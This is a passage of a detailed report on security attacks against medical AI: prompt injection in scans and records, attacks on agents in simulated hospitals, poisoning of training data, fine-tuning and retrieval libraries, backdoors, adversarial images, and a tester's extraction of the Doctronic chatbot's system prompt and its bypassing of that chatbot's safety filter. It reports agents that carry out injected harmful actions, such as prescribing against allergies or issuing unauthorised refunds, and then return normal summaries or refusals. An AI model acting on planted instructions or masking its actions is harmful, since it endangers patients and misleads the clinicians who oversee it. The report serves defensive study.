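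Faint or tiny text worked about as well as obvious text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. On Claude 3 Opus, low contrast cut the miss rate from 69% to 14%. That is lower than the 35% it missed without any attack, so the model probably couldn't read the instruction. To stay hidden, an attacker therefore needs text that the model can read but the clinician can't, and how faint or small that text can be depends on the model.

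Clusmann and colleagues tested a line in the prompt reminding the model to behave ethically. They also had a second copy of the model look for malicious content and check the first copy's answer, then tried both measures together. None of this worked for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical reminder reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 64.8% to 27.8%. The second copy may have failed because it received the same image, containing the same instruction.

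In this study, a sentence in the image could make a model miss a cancer it could otherwise detect. The exact percentages deserve little weight because there were only 18 patients. Even without an attack, the best model missed one in six obvious cancers, so nobody should have relied on these models to read scans.

### What newer models do

All four of those models date from the first half of 2024, and their makers have since replaced them. No one seems to have published a direct repeat of the test on 2026 models, so the evidence on newer systems comes from experiments that differ in important ways.

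The closest study is *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the oncology study. The researchers showed models 100 short clips of surgery and colonoscopy and asked, for example, whether there was bleeding or a needle left in the abdomen. To attack the models, they put a small caption with the wrong answer in the corner of the video, styled as the output of an automatic detector. Although the paper calls this prompt injection, the caption contains no instruction, so it is closer to a forged test result.

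With the caption on screen throughout, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 80% to 50% and that of OpenAI's o4-mini-high from 65% to 24%. The older Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 74% to 22%, so Gemini improved somewhat between generations. When the caption appeared only in the first frame, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell only to 71%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers also occasionally included a warning that the caption and the video did not match.

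Zhang and colleagues then asked the models to assess the colour, flow, source and quantity of blood before deciding whether there was bleeding. The false caption made these descriptions wrong too. The researchers interpret this as damage to the model's perception, but the model may instead have followed the caption and produced descriptions to fit it. Asking for the descriptions was not a reliable check, because it improved one model's accuracy under attack and worsened another's.

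Text hidden in web pages has succeeded much less often against some recent models. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) tested whether planted content could make an agent endorse an attacker's claim. In its health example, the visible page is a neutral guide to supplements for type 2 diabetes, and the hidden text promotes a product that the guide never mentions. When the hidden text was an instruction to the agent, Gemini 3 Flash followed it in 2.3% of trials, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M2.7 never did. A defensive prompt reduced Gemini's rate to zero.

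A rate of 2.3% is low for one reading of one page, but many people's tools may read the same page. If each reading is independent and the attack works with probability $p$, the chance that it works at least once in $n$ readings is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n,$$

which is about 90% for $p = 0.023$ and $n = 100$. Real readings aren't fully independent, since similar questions to the same model tend to succeed or fail together, so the true chance could be a good deal lower.

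These results also come from fixed attacks. A real attacker can revise an attack that fails, and success rates have been much higher in tests that allow this.

### What changes when the model can act

If a clinician's AI tool only answers questions, a planted instruction can at worst make it give bad advice, which the clinician may reject. An agent can act on the instruction before the clinician reads anything. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test of agents in a simulated health-record system, shows how much access such an agent may have. It can look up diagnoses, laboratory results, notes and medication orders, and it can create medication orders, referrals, test requests, appointments and messages to patients.

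An agent works in a loop. The model receives the task and everything that has happened so far, then writes a request to use a tool. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the input. If $x_k$ is the input at step $k$, $a_k$ the model's request and $o_k$ the tool's result, the next input is

$$x_{k+1} = x_k \oplus a_k \oplus o_k.$$

An instruction in the referral letter enters through $o_k$ when the agent opens the file. It then stays in the input for the later steps, including the one where the agent writes an order. The doctor asked only about a dose, and she may never see the steps in between.

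Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, give an example from a simulated telephone company. A user asked an agent running GPT-5.2 to summarise a discussion on a technicians' forum, to which an attacker had added a fake internal note. The agent refunded an order that was not eligible for a refund, then returned a normal summary that would not have alerted the user. The equivalent in a clinic would be an agent that summarises Mrs Calder's letter well but also changes her apixaban order without being asked.

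Chen, Liu and colleagues found that agents built with OpenAI's and Google's software kits often carried out the harmful action and then refused to do it, so a clinician who saw only the refusal would think the attack had failed. The researchers suggest this happens because the agents send several tool requests in one batch, which leaves the model little chance to check each one.

The instruction can also make the agent look up records unrelated to the question and send them elsewhere. The agent's permissions determine which records it can open and where it can send them. Goh and colleagues use the term "excessive agency" for giving a model more access than its job requires. An agent that can open only Mrs Calder's chart can't leak another patient's, whatever the letter contains.

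Other models may then receive the instruction or its results. In the multi-agent systems that *The Model Knows Better* tested, several models discuss a case after reading the same record, so one planted line reaches all of them. Models can also work in sequence. Suppose one tool summarises the letter, the summary goes into the chart, and a renewal system reads it a month later. By then the text comes from the hospital's own software, so a check aimed at outside documents would let it through.

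*Caging the Agents* (2026) retells a non-medical case in which malicious instructions reached an agent through a file linked from its memory. Someone other than the agent's owner persuaded it to help write a "constitution" in an online file that outsiders could edit, and the agent's memory held a link to that file. Malicious instructions later appeared in the file, presented as holidays on which the agent should behave in certain ways. The agent then tried to shut down other agents, remove people from a chat server and send unauthorised emails. The file was harmless when the agent first linked to it, so a single check at that point would not have caught the instructions.

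### Tests on medical agents

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Cyber Attack Risks of Medical AI Agents*, gave agents a web search tool and an email account. The agents ran on seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o1-mini, and DeepSeek-R1. The questions covered topics that patients look up, such as hospitals and pill dispensers, and topics for clinicians, such as treatment guidelines. The researchers saved real search results, added text to copies of the pages, and ran each experiment three times.

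In one attack, a product's page contained an instruction for the agent to recommend the product and put it first. This worked in 36% of cases with o1-mini and 34% with DeepSeek-R1, and it raised products by an average of 1.8 to 3.5 places on the agent's list. It worked less often with Llama 3.2, and Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the model being worse at following instructions in general. Other planted instructions were to email the user's conversation to the attacker or to include a malicious link in the answer, and the researchers report that such attacks worked on most of the mainstream models.

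They also added pages describing services that did not exist, with no instruction to the agent. This is poisoning under the distinction above, and it worked far more often than the instructions did, in 90% of cases with DeepSeek-R1 and 76% with GPT-4o. The success rates for the two attacks measure different outcomes, though, since repeating a search result is easier than reordering a list.

The DTap platform tests newer models in a more clinical setting. Its simulated hospital gives agents 22 tools for examining patients, ordering tests, prescribing and billing. In the indirect tests, the user makes an ordinary request, but a third party has planted text somewhere in the agent's environment. An automated attacker rewrote each attack up to ten times, stopping if it worked on a stand-in agent, such as one running GPT-5.1. Chen, Liu and colleagues then replayed a selection of the successful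 attacks, unchanged, on other agents.

| Model and agent software | All medical attacks | Unneeded costly test ordered | Patient's allergy ignored | Personal data accessed or exposed without need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 16.6% | 0% | 60.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI Agents SDK | 37.5% | 84.6% | 10.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, OpenAI Agents SDK | 47.2% | 92.3% | 30.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Google ADK | 49.1% | 61.5% | 43.3% | 16.7% |
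| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 51.7% | 26.9% | 66.7% | 56.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI Agents SDK | 62.1% | 34.6% | 70.0% | 40.0% |

Two other models were tested with OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. GPT-5.5 fell near the low end of this range at 19.1%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro near the high end at 65.9%. Judging by the percentages for single categories, each category had only about 25 to 30 attacks, so small differences between categories mean little.

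The overall rate is a poor guide to safety. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall rate, yet in 60% of the allergy attacks it prescribed a drug the patient was allergic to. GPT-5.4 did so in 10% but was easily led into ordering expensive tests. Part of the allergy problem exists without hidden text, since agents complied in 23% to 67% of cases, depending on the model and software, when the user openly told them to prescribe such a drug.

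Attacks worked best when the resulting action looked defensible. Most agents could be led to prescribe a more expensive drug, but most never ordered an absurd number of tests. In one case, an agent running GPT-5.4 correctly diagnosed internal hemorrhoids in a patient with rectal bleeding, after a simple examination had already shown them. It also ordered a colonoscopy and a pelvic MRI because a fake hospital policy required at least one advanced study for every patient. Some doctors would want a colonoscopy anyway, depending on the patient's age. The medical results don't show how often agents ordered such tests without tampering, so the attacks may not have caused every costly test the researchers counted.

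That fake policy was in the description of the test-ordering tool, which the agent reads to learn how the tool works, and not in the patient's record. Editing a tool description requires the access of a supplier or an insider with technical rights, whereas anyone who can send a letter can get text into a chart. DTap counts both as indirect attacks. Across its 14 fields of work, instructions in tool descriptions and in the agent's own skill files succeeded more often than instructions in emails, documents and other outside material. The hospital figures therefore probably overstate how often a tampered letter would succeed.

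The researchers kept only attacks that had already succeeded against a stand-in model, GPT-5.1, which raises the rates, perhaps most for the closely related GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. But they did not adapt the attacks to the other models, which lowers the rates. An attacker who knew which model a hospital used could adapt them.

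## What can poisoned training data and altered scans do?

A clinical AI tool can give a doctor bad advice even when the patient's chart is accurate and nobody has inserted malicious instructions into the prompt. Someone may have planted false articles in the model's training data, changed a guideline in the hospital's library, or altered the pixels of a scan. A filter that searches the prompt for commands would not detect any of these attacks.

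### False articles in the training text

Developers first train an LLM on a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts that text well. If the collection contains false medical articles, the model learns to predict those too.

AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises a data-poisoning test that Daniel Alber and colleagues at New York University published in Nature Medicine. They used the Pile, a public collection of training text. According to TechSpot, they chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and had GPT-3.5 write convincing misinformation about them. They replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of the three fields with it, then trained models on the altered data.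 These models produced more misinformation about the targeted topics and more harmful content on medical subjects the researchers had not targeted.

The team then tried much smaller amounts. Replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%, according to the paper as quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*. This took 2,000 false articles, which cost $5 to generate.

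That 4.8% increase could be relative or in percentage points. If 10 in 100 answers were harmful before the attack, about 10.5 would be harmful after a relative increase, and nearly 15 after a percentage-point increase. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* also describes the test prompts as adversarial, so the rate for ordinary questions could be lower. On either reading, the effect is far weaker than that of Lee and colleagues' prompt attacks, which nearly always succeeded. But this kind of poisoning requires no access to a hospital, and it affects everyone who uses the model.

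An attacker would need to get the articles into a developer's collection. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the senior researcher Eric Oermann works, says an attacker could hide a fake study in a web page's invisible code just when the programs that gather training text are due to visit. The team's example was a fabricated study on the safety of opening the skull without anaesthesia. NYU Langone also says that the team put misinformation into GPT-4 and LLaMA 2. That claim is almost certainly wrong, because outsiders can't retrain GPT-4, and TechSpot mentions LLaMA 2 only in an estimate of what a larger attack would cost.

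The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks. Part of the reason may be that few benchmark questions cover the targeted subjects. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 10 of them about vaccines, and the poisoned model gets three more of those wrong. Its score falls by 0.3 percentage points, well within the standard error of about 1.3 points for a score of 80%. This can't be the whole explanation, since the models also did worse on subjects that the researchers had not targeted. The test format probably matters too, because many medical benchmarks ask the model to pick from a list, and a model that picks the right option may still write something harmful when it answers in its own words.

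Prompt engineering and further training on instructions did not repair the poisoned models, so Alber and colleagues built a separate check on their output. It picks out medical terms in an answer and compares the claims with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships, such as which drugs treat which conditions. The check caught 91.9% of harmful content, according to NYU Langone. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines the share of harmful content that the check catches, $R$, with the share of its warnings that are correct, $P$:

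$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

With $R = 0.919$ and $F_1 = 0.857$, $P$ is about 0.80, so about one in five warnings was a false alarm. The proportion of false alarms would be higher in a hospital where harmful answers are rarer than in the test. A check like this can also test only the relationships in its graph, so it could miss a wrong dose or an omitted caution.

### When a few hundred documents are enough

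Some poisoning creates a backdoor, which means the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, and then does what the attacker wants. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested how many documents it takes to create a backdoor. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights each, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish into the training data.

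With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger made models of every size produce gibberish, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their proportion when the researchers made a model switch from English to German, or comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

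Souly and colleagues did not test medical advice, and their result may not carry over to false statements about well-known subjects. Imagine an idealised model that has seen $n_f$ false and $n_t$ true continuations of the same kind of passage, and reproduces them in proportion:

$$P(\text{false}) \approx \frac{n_f}{n_f + n_t}.$$

A made-up trigger phrase appears only in the poisoned documents, so $n_t$ is zero and the model produces the false continuation however much other text the collection contains. But the collection already contains a vast number of true statements about vaccines. Real models do more than count, but this difference would explain why 250 documents can install a backdoor while 2,000 articles only modestly increased vaccine misinformation. It also suggests that obscure topics, such as a rare drug interaction, are easier to poison than well-known ones.

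According to TechSpot, the NYU team estimated that an attack on the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, which was trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. The estimate assumes that the number of poisoned articles must grow in proportion to the training data. A backdoor could require far fewer poisoned articles.

### Poisoned fine-tuning

Developers often adapt a finished model to medicine by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Nature Communications), tested the effect of malicious examples. They had GPT-4 shorten 1,200 hospital discharge notes from a public research database. For each note, they generated normal and harmful answers to three requests: whether to recommend a COVID-19 vaccine, which drug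 to prescribe, and which tests to order. The harmful answers discouraged vaccination, paired ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin, a combination that raises the risk of bleeding, or added unnecessary scans.

The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and six open models on answers to 1,000 of the notes and tested them on the other 200. The poisoned models gave harmful answers to normal requests. The table compares each model fine-tuned on clean answers with the same model fine-tuned on poisoned ones.

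| Model | Recommends the vaccine, clean → poisoned | Recommends the dangerous combination, clean → poisoned | Recommends an MRI scan, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% → 20.4% | 0.5% → 60.2% | 45.5% → 97.0% |
| GPT-4 | 99.5% → 2.5% | 1.0% → 77.1% | 21.9% → 85.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% → 12.9% | 5.5% → 94.5% | 46.8% → 98.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 86.6% → 2.5% | 1.0% → 80.6% | 18.9% → 83.6% |

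These effects are huge, but the models that the researchers checked for side effects had trained only on poisoned answers. When the team mixed clean and poisoned examples, the harmful behaviour increased with the poisoned share, and for CT scans and X-rays it levelled off only when that share reached about 75%. Souly and colleagues found the opposite, probably because their attack used a trigger and this one didn't. Without a trigger, the clean and poisoned examples gave competing answers to the same request, so the balance between them mattered.

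The researchers conclude that poisoning caused little or no loss of ordinary ability, but two of nine comparisons between clean and poisoned versions of GPT-4o show drops too large to be explained by chance in the sampling of questions. The model that learned to argue against vaccines fell from 73.6% to 69.9% on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions, and the one that learned the dangerous drug combination fell from 67.7% to 61.2% on PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts. Most of the nine comparisons, which covered three medical benchmarks, show little change, and on one task the poisoned version scored slightly higher on all three benchmarks.

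A hospital would struggle to use such a drop as a warning, because it would not have a clean copy of the model for comparison. One of the clean models scored only 61.6% on PubMedQA, about the same as the poisoned one. An unusual pattern of recommendations does not prove tampering either. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-4 recommended the vaccine for every patient and Llama 2 70B for only 8% of them. The poisoned models also gave reasons for their advice, which makes it more persuasive to a doctor who reads only one answer.

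Yang, Jin and colleagues found that poisoned training left larger numbers in the small set of extra weights that fine-tuning adds to Llama 3.3, but judging what counts as large again requires a clean version of the model to compare against. Rewording the request before passing it to the model reduced the attack's success on GPT-4o by about 43% on average. The reduction was only about 10% if the attacker had included reworded requests in the poisoned training data.

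Attacks that use a trigger need a much smaller share of poisoned data. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026) describes a counselling model that learned to propose a specific antidepressant after a trigger, even though fewer than 0.6% of the dialogue turns in its training data were poisoned. The model rarely did this without the trigger, and its ordinary counselling remained about as good as before.

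Someone who has a model's files can alter the model directly, without poisoning its training data. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, inserted false medical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights while preserving its performance on other biomedical tasks. A hospital that downloads a free medical model from a public website is therefore trusting that whoever uploaded it has not tampered with it.

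### Who could add the samples?

In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Journal of Medical Internet Research, 2026), Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a health care model, typically with a success rate of at least 60%. They argue that many hospital employees could add that many samples during their normal work, including radiology technicians, pathology staff, people who enter data in the health record, data analysts and research coordinators. None of them would need access to the model or its code.

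Federated learning, in which several hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records, gives attackers another way to tamper with a model. Each hospital trains a copy on its own patients' records and sends only the changes in the weights to a coordinator, who combines them. A compromised hospital can send malicious changes, and the coordinator can't inspect the records behind them. Abtahi and colleagues expect tracing the source to be very difficult, partly because privacy rules limit who may examine which data.

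Abtahi and colleagues' most elaborate scenario involves AI scribes. An attacker recruits 200 to 500 people to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe scripted symptoms. The scribes record these accounts accurately, and the health system later trains its models on the notes. The researchers estimate the cost at $20,000 to $200,000 and give the scenario a low confidence rating because it has no precedent.

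The finding about 100 to 500 samples is weaker than it sounds, because much of the evidence comes from laboratory tests on standard collections of everyday photographs or general text, and all eight of the paper's attack scenarios are hypothetical. The estimates of how long an attack would go unnoticed, commonly 6 to 12 months, are expert judgements.

The paper's opening example also goes further than the evidence supports. In it, 250 poisoned images among a million make a model miss early lung cancers in certain demographic groups. Backdoor tests usually use an artificial trigger that never appears in clean data, but clean data would include patients from the targeted group. If the million images included 5,000 correctly labelled cancers from that group, the 250 poisoned images would make up less than 5% of the group's cancer images, and the model would have many correct examples to counter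 them. The attack is more plausible for a rare disease or a small group.

An artificial trigger avoids that competition, but the attacker has to get it into the patient's scan or record when the hospital uses the model. A technician who still works there can do this easily. Someone who left before the hospital deployed the model would need an accomplice, or a trigger that appears without anyone adding it.

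### False documents in a retrieval library

Poisoning a retrieval library is simpler because nobody has to retrain anything, and a false document can take effect the same day. To do harm, the document has to pass two stages:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{fetched}) \times P(\text{misled} \mid \text{fetched}).$$

In the first stage, most systems convert the question and every passage into lists of numbers called embeddings, then compare them to find passages similar in meaning to the question. An attacker therefore wants a document that closely matches the questions doctors are likely to ask, as a hospital's own guideline on apixaban already does.

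US labelling halves the apixaban dose for patients like Mrs Calder if they meet two of three criteria, one of which is being 80 or older. Mrs Calder is 79. If someone changed "80" to "75" in the hospital's copy of the guideline, she would wrongly appear to meet the age criterion and might receive half the dose she needs to prevent a stroke. The altered guideline would contain no instruction to the model and no strange wording, and a doctor who clicked on the citation would find the same false number.

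Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) studied the second stage in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*. They gave models common health questions with documents that assessors had rated as helpful or harmful, and with false documents that an LLM had written to look credible. The false documents made the models answer correctly substantially less often. The models held up better when they were also given helpful documents, much as the true sentences in Zhou and colleagues' test protected against the false ones. The models also resisted false claims about COVID-19 better than other health misinformation, and the researchers suggest that safety training on that subject is the reason.

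Good documents may offer less protection in a hospital library than on the open web. A library might have only one local guideline on a subject, so an insider who edits it also removes the correct version. An outsider who adds a false web page would leave the true one in place, giving the model some evidence against the false claim.

### Changes too small to see

To turn a scan $x$ with the correct label $y$ into an adversarial example, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that makes the model $f$ as wrong as possible without altering any pixel by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$:

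$$\max_{\delta} \; L\big(f(x + \delta),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's output is, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel.

A very simple model shows why tiny changes can be enough. Suppose it multiplies each pixel's brightness, from 0 to 1, by a weight of either +0.02 or −0.02, then adds the results to get a cancer score $s$, which it converts into a probability with $1/(1 + e^{-s})$. The image is 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in all. A scan that shows cancer has a score of 2, which gives a cancer probability of 88%.

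The attacker darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by one grey level out of 255, and brightens each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Every change lowers the score slightly, and the total is

$$50{,}176 \times 0.02 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 3.9.$$

The score falls to about −1.9 and the probability to 13%. A radiologist would see no difference. Random noise of the same size would typically shift the score by only about 0.02, because most of the small changes would cancel out. So a model that performs well on noisy scans from real machines can still fail on noise an attacker has chosen to change its score.

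Real image models are far more complicated, but many behave roughly like this one when the changes to an image are very small. An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate which way to shift each pixel, shift the pixels slightly, and repeat. An attacker without a copy can submit many slightly different images and estimate which way to shift the pixels from the changes in the output.

Samuel Finlayson and colleagues brought the problem to wide medical attention with *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Science, 2019). In one example, a small change to a photograph of a harmless mole led a model to classify it as malignant. They worried less about saboteurs than about people with a financial interest, such as providers whose payment depends on how an insurer's software classifies an image.

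The same year, Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues published *CT-GAN*, which used a neural network to add convincing lung nodules to CT scans or remove real ones. The altered scans deceived both radiologists and a screening model, even when the radiologists had been warned about the attack. A radiologist's own reading is a safeguard against adversarial examples, which leave the cancer visible, but it is a much weaker one when the cancer has been removed from the image.

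Both studies tested image models that are long out of date. Newer systems often combine images with text and may look up similar cases before answering. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attacked such systems built on GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, a Claude 4.5 model and the medical model LLaVA-Med. When given a new chest X-ray or tissue image, these systems find the most similar image in a library and pass that image's report to the model.

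The researchers added 40 poisoned pairs of images and reports to each library, less than 1% of its contents. They altered the pixels of each image so that the search software would match it to many patients' scans. They had GPT-5 rewrite the reports to be plausible but wrong, for example by making a finding sound less severe or delaying a follow-up. Gross errors would have worked less well, because the models tend to correct them.

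Across all five models and several tasks, the attack reduced performance by 8.78% on average. The researchers report most scores on a scale where guessing counts as zero. Converted back to ordinary accuracy, and averaged over two search programs, GPT-5's results on true-or-false questions about one set of chest X-rays were as follows:

| Library | GPT-5's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 81% |
| Clean | 87% |
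| Poisoned | 83% |
| Poisoned, counting only scans for which the search fetched a poisoned entry | 75% |

On these questions, even the poisoned library was slightly better than none, because most searches still found genuine reports. The patients harmed were those whose scans matched a poisoned entry. Some of those scans may have been harder to read anyway, so the poison may not explain the whole difference between 83% and 75%.

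The altered pixels in this attack caused the search software to retrieve the false report and pass it to the model. When the researchers kept the altered images but restored the original reports, performance recovered. The study is therefore good evidence that small changes can fool the search software, but it doesn't show that they could make GPT-5 misread the patient's own scan. The attack could also change each pixel by up to 16 grey levels out of 255, which is a fairly large amount. This might show as faint grain in the smooth areas of an X-ray, although Yang, Zheng and colleagues call it imperceptible.

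The attackers in this study needed a sample of the library's contents and a way to add entries, but not a copy of the search software or knowledge of which scans doctors would submit. Filters that removed unusual images, unusual text and mismatched pairs made little difference to how often the search fetched the poisoned entries.

### How likely is each attack?

Most of these attacks have a simpler alternative that achieves much the same result.

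| Attack | What the attacker must be able to do | Simpler alternative |
|---|---|---|
| False articles in training text | Publish web pages before a developer collects them | Publish pages that a search tool will fetch now |
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | Add records or labels that a developer will train on | Falsify the patient's own record |
| Altered model weights | Supply the model, or persuade a hospital to download it | Write a malicious system prompt |
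| False document in a library | Edit the library, or publish a page that the tool searches | None that is much simpler |
| Adversarial change to a scan | Alter the file before the model reads it, and copy or repeatedly query the model | Swap in another patient's scan, or edit the report |

Someone who can alter Mrs Calder's scan can usually replace it with a healthy person's scan instead. This is simpler because it requires no knowledge of machine learning and works on any model, and it can also mislead the radiologist. Changing a number in a laboratory report is even easier. A replaced scan may still be detected if a radiologist compares it with an older one and notices that the anatomy doesn't match.

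An adversarial change makes more sense when software makes the decision and a person might check the image later. For example, an insurer's model might approve payment for an operation if it detects disease in the scan. A dishonest clinic could alter the pixels to make the model detect disease, and an auditor would still find a genuine scan of the right patient. The clinic could then claim that the software had made a mistake. However, billing for work that never took place is an older fraud and requires less skill.

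A supplier who wants to promote a drug would find it easier to tamper with the system prompt than to poison the fine-tuning data. In tests by Yang, Jin and colleagues, malicious text in the system prompt led GPT-4o to recommend the dangerous drug combination in 61% of cases, about the same rate as poisoned fine-tuning. Poisoned fine-tuning is harder to detect, though, because it changes the model's weights, which an auditor can't read the way they can read a system prompt.

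Poisoning the web is cheap, but the attacker has little control over the outcome. The developer may filter out the articles, train on an older collection or weaken the effect with later training, and the attacker may have to wait months to learn whether the attack worked. The method therefore suits someone who wants to spread a general belief, for example about vaccines, but is a poor way to change one patient's treatment. Training data can also be contaminated without an attacker. TechSpot notes that false health claims are already common online, and that even PubMed, the main index of medical research, includes papers on treatments that doctors have since abandoned.

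Editing a retrieval library is the most worrying of these attacks for a hospital that already uses an AI adviser. An employee with ordinary editing rights can change the text in minutes, see at once whether the tool's answers change, and restore the original before anyone checks. In the meantime, the edit affects every patient whose doctor asks the tool about the subject of the altered text.

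## What have testers found in products already in use?

Most of the experiments described so far used bare models, simulated hospitals or small libraries that the researchers had built. A product on the market has extra safeguards that may stop an attack, such as filters, database checks and a doctor's approval. It may also have features that help an attack, for example by saving the model's output and feeding it back in later. Two security companies have published accounts of attacks on three products that patients or clinicians were using in 2025 and 2026.

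Both companies earn money from AI security, which gives them a reason to publish alarming results. In their accounts, they don't mention clinical products that resisted the testers or say how many attempts failed. The accounts can show that an attack was possible, but not how common such weaknesses are.

### An opioid dose in a doctor's briefing

Doctronic, a New York company, runs a telehealth clinic with its own doctors in all 50 US states, according to MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot*. Patients who want to see a doctor first describe their problem to a chatbot. The chatbot writes a summary in the standard format of a clinical note, with an assessment and a plan, and the software sends it to the doctor before the video call. According to the chatbot's instructions, the wait for a doctor is 10 to 15 minutes, so the doctor has little time to study the note.

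Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)* describes a January 2026 test of the Doctronic chatbot. The testers got it to disclose its system prompt and then to accept made-up official announcements as updates to that prompt. One announcement, from a regulator that doesn't exist, set a new standard dose of 30 mg every 12 hours for OxyContin, a slow-release form of the opioid oxycodone. That is three times the typical level for most adults, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*.

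The testers then posed as a patient with chronic back pain and asked only for the standard dose. The chatbot wrote a note for the doctor that recommended starting the patient on 30 mg every 12 hours, or 60 mg a day instead of the usual 20 mg. An excessive dose can slow breathing dangerously in someone who is not used to opioids.

The invented patient was starting the drug, although Axios describes this as tripling a patient's prescribed dose. A doctor would therefore have had no earlier prescription to compare with the note and would have had to recognise that the dose itself was too high. The high dose also appeared as the software's own recommendation. A doctor might have been suspicious if the patient had asked for three times the normal amount.

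The chatbot also claimed that regulators had suspended COVID-19 vaccines, recommended methamphetamine for social withdrawal and gave instructions for making the drug. The testers lacked the expertise to judge whether those instructions would work. Such answers go to the person who set up the conversation, whereas the note goes to a doctor who hasn't seen the conversation and may not know anything is wrong.

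Mindgard ended its test at the note and did not request or fill a prescription or interfere with a real consultation, so nobody knows whether a doctor would have followed the recommendation. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, told Axios that a licensed physician reviews every prescription nationwide before authorising it. He also said that all the company's programmes exclude controlled drugs such as OxyContin, whatever a conversation or note contains.

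If the company's ban on controlled drugs holds, the opioid in the test was one of the drugs least likely to reach a patient. A note might instead recommend the wrong dose of an ordinary drug, such as a blood thinner. That error would be more likely to reach a patient because the ban would not apply, and the main safeguard would be the doctor who reads the note. Mindgard says the same attack would work with any medication, but it gives no other example in its account of a false dose in a doctor's note.

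Mindgard worries that Doctronic's advertised accuracy will make doctors less likely to question the notes. Doctronic told Utah regulators that its AI matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. A paper by Doctronic scientists, also based on 500 consultations, found that the AI's diagnoses matched those of doctors 80% of the time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*. The two figures can both be right because different diagnoses may lead to the same treatment, but neither covers notes that someone has manipulated.

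### Did the false dose last beyond one session?

The attack did not change Doctronic's model or what other users saw. Mindgard says this itself. But it also reports that the software saved the patient's note and added it to the system prompt in later chats, as medical history. If $s$ is the system prompt, $m$ the saved note and $q$ the patient's new question, the input to a later chat is roughly

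$$x = s \oplus m \oplus q.$$

The fake announcement is no longer in the input, but the dose it led to remains in a note that the chatbot wrote. The note is harder to recognize as false than the announcement was. According to Mindgard, the 30 mg dose carried over into new chats without a second attack, and a user could delete the original conversation to hide the attack.

Pavelle described the test differently to MedCity News, saying that the testers had made a chatbot generate unsafe text "during a single session", and that this text neither authorised a prescription nor changed the system for other users. The last two points fit the testers' account. "A single session" fits only if it refers to the attack and not to its effect. His published replies don't mention the saved note, and no one appears to have published an independent check of whether the effect carried over.

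If the carry-over is real, it affects only one account, which limits the damage. But Mindgard suggests that someone could prepare a conversation for another member of the household, who might not know it had been tampered with. A saved note would make this easier, because the victim could start a new chat and still get advice based on the false dose.

Doctronic also told MedCity News that a second AI layer, the "guardian", monitors conversations for risky behaviour and medical emergencies and can intervene. Mindgard found that a safety filter closed some harmful chats, but the testers could reopen them and continue. It isn't clear whether that filter was the guardian.

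### What the Utah pilot allows

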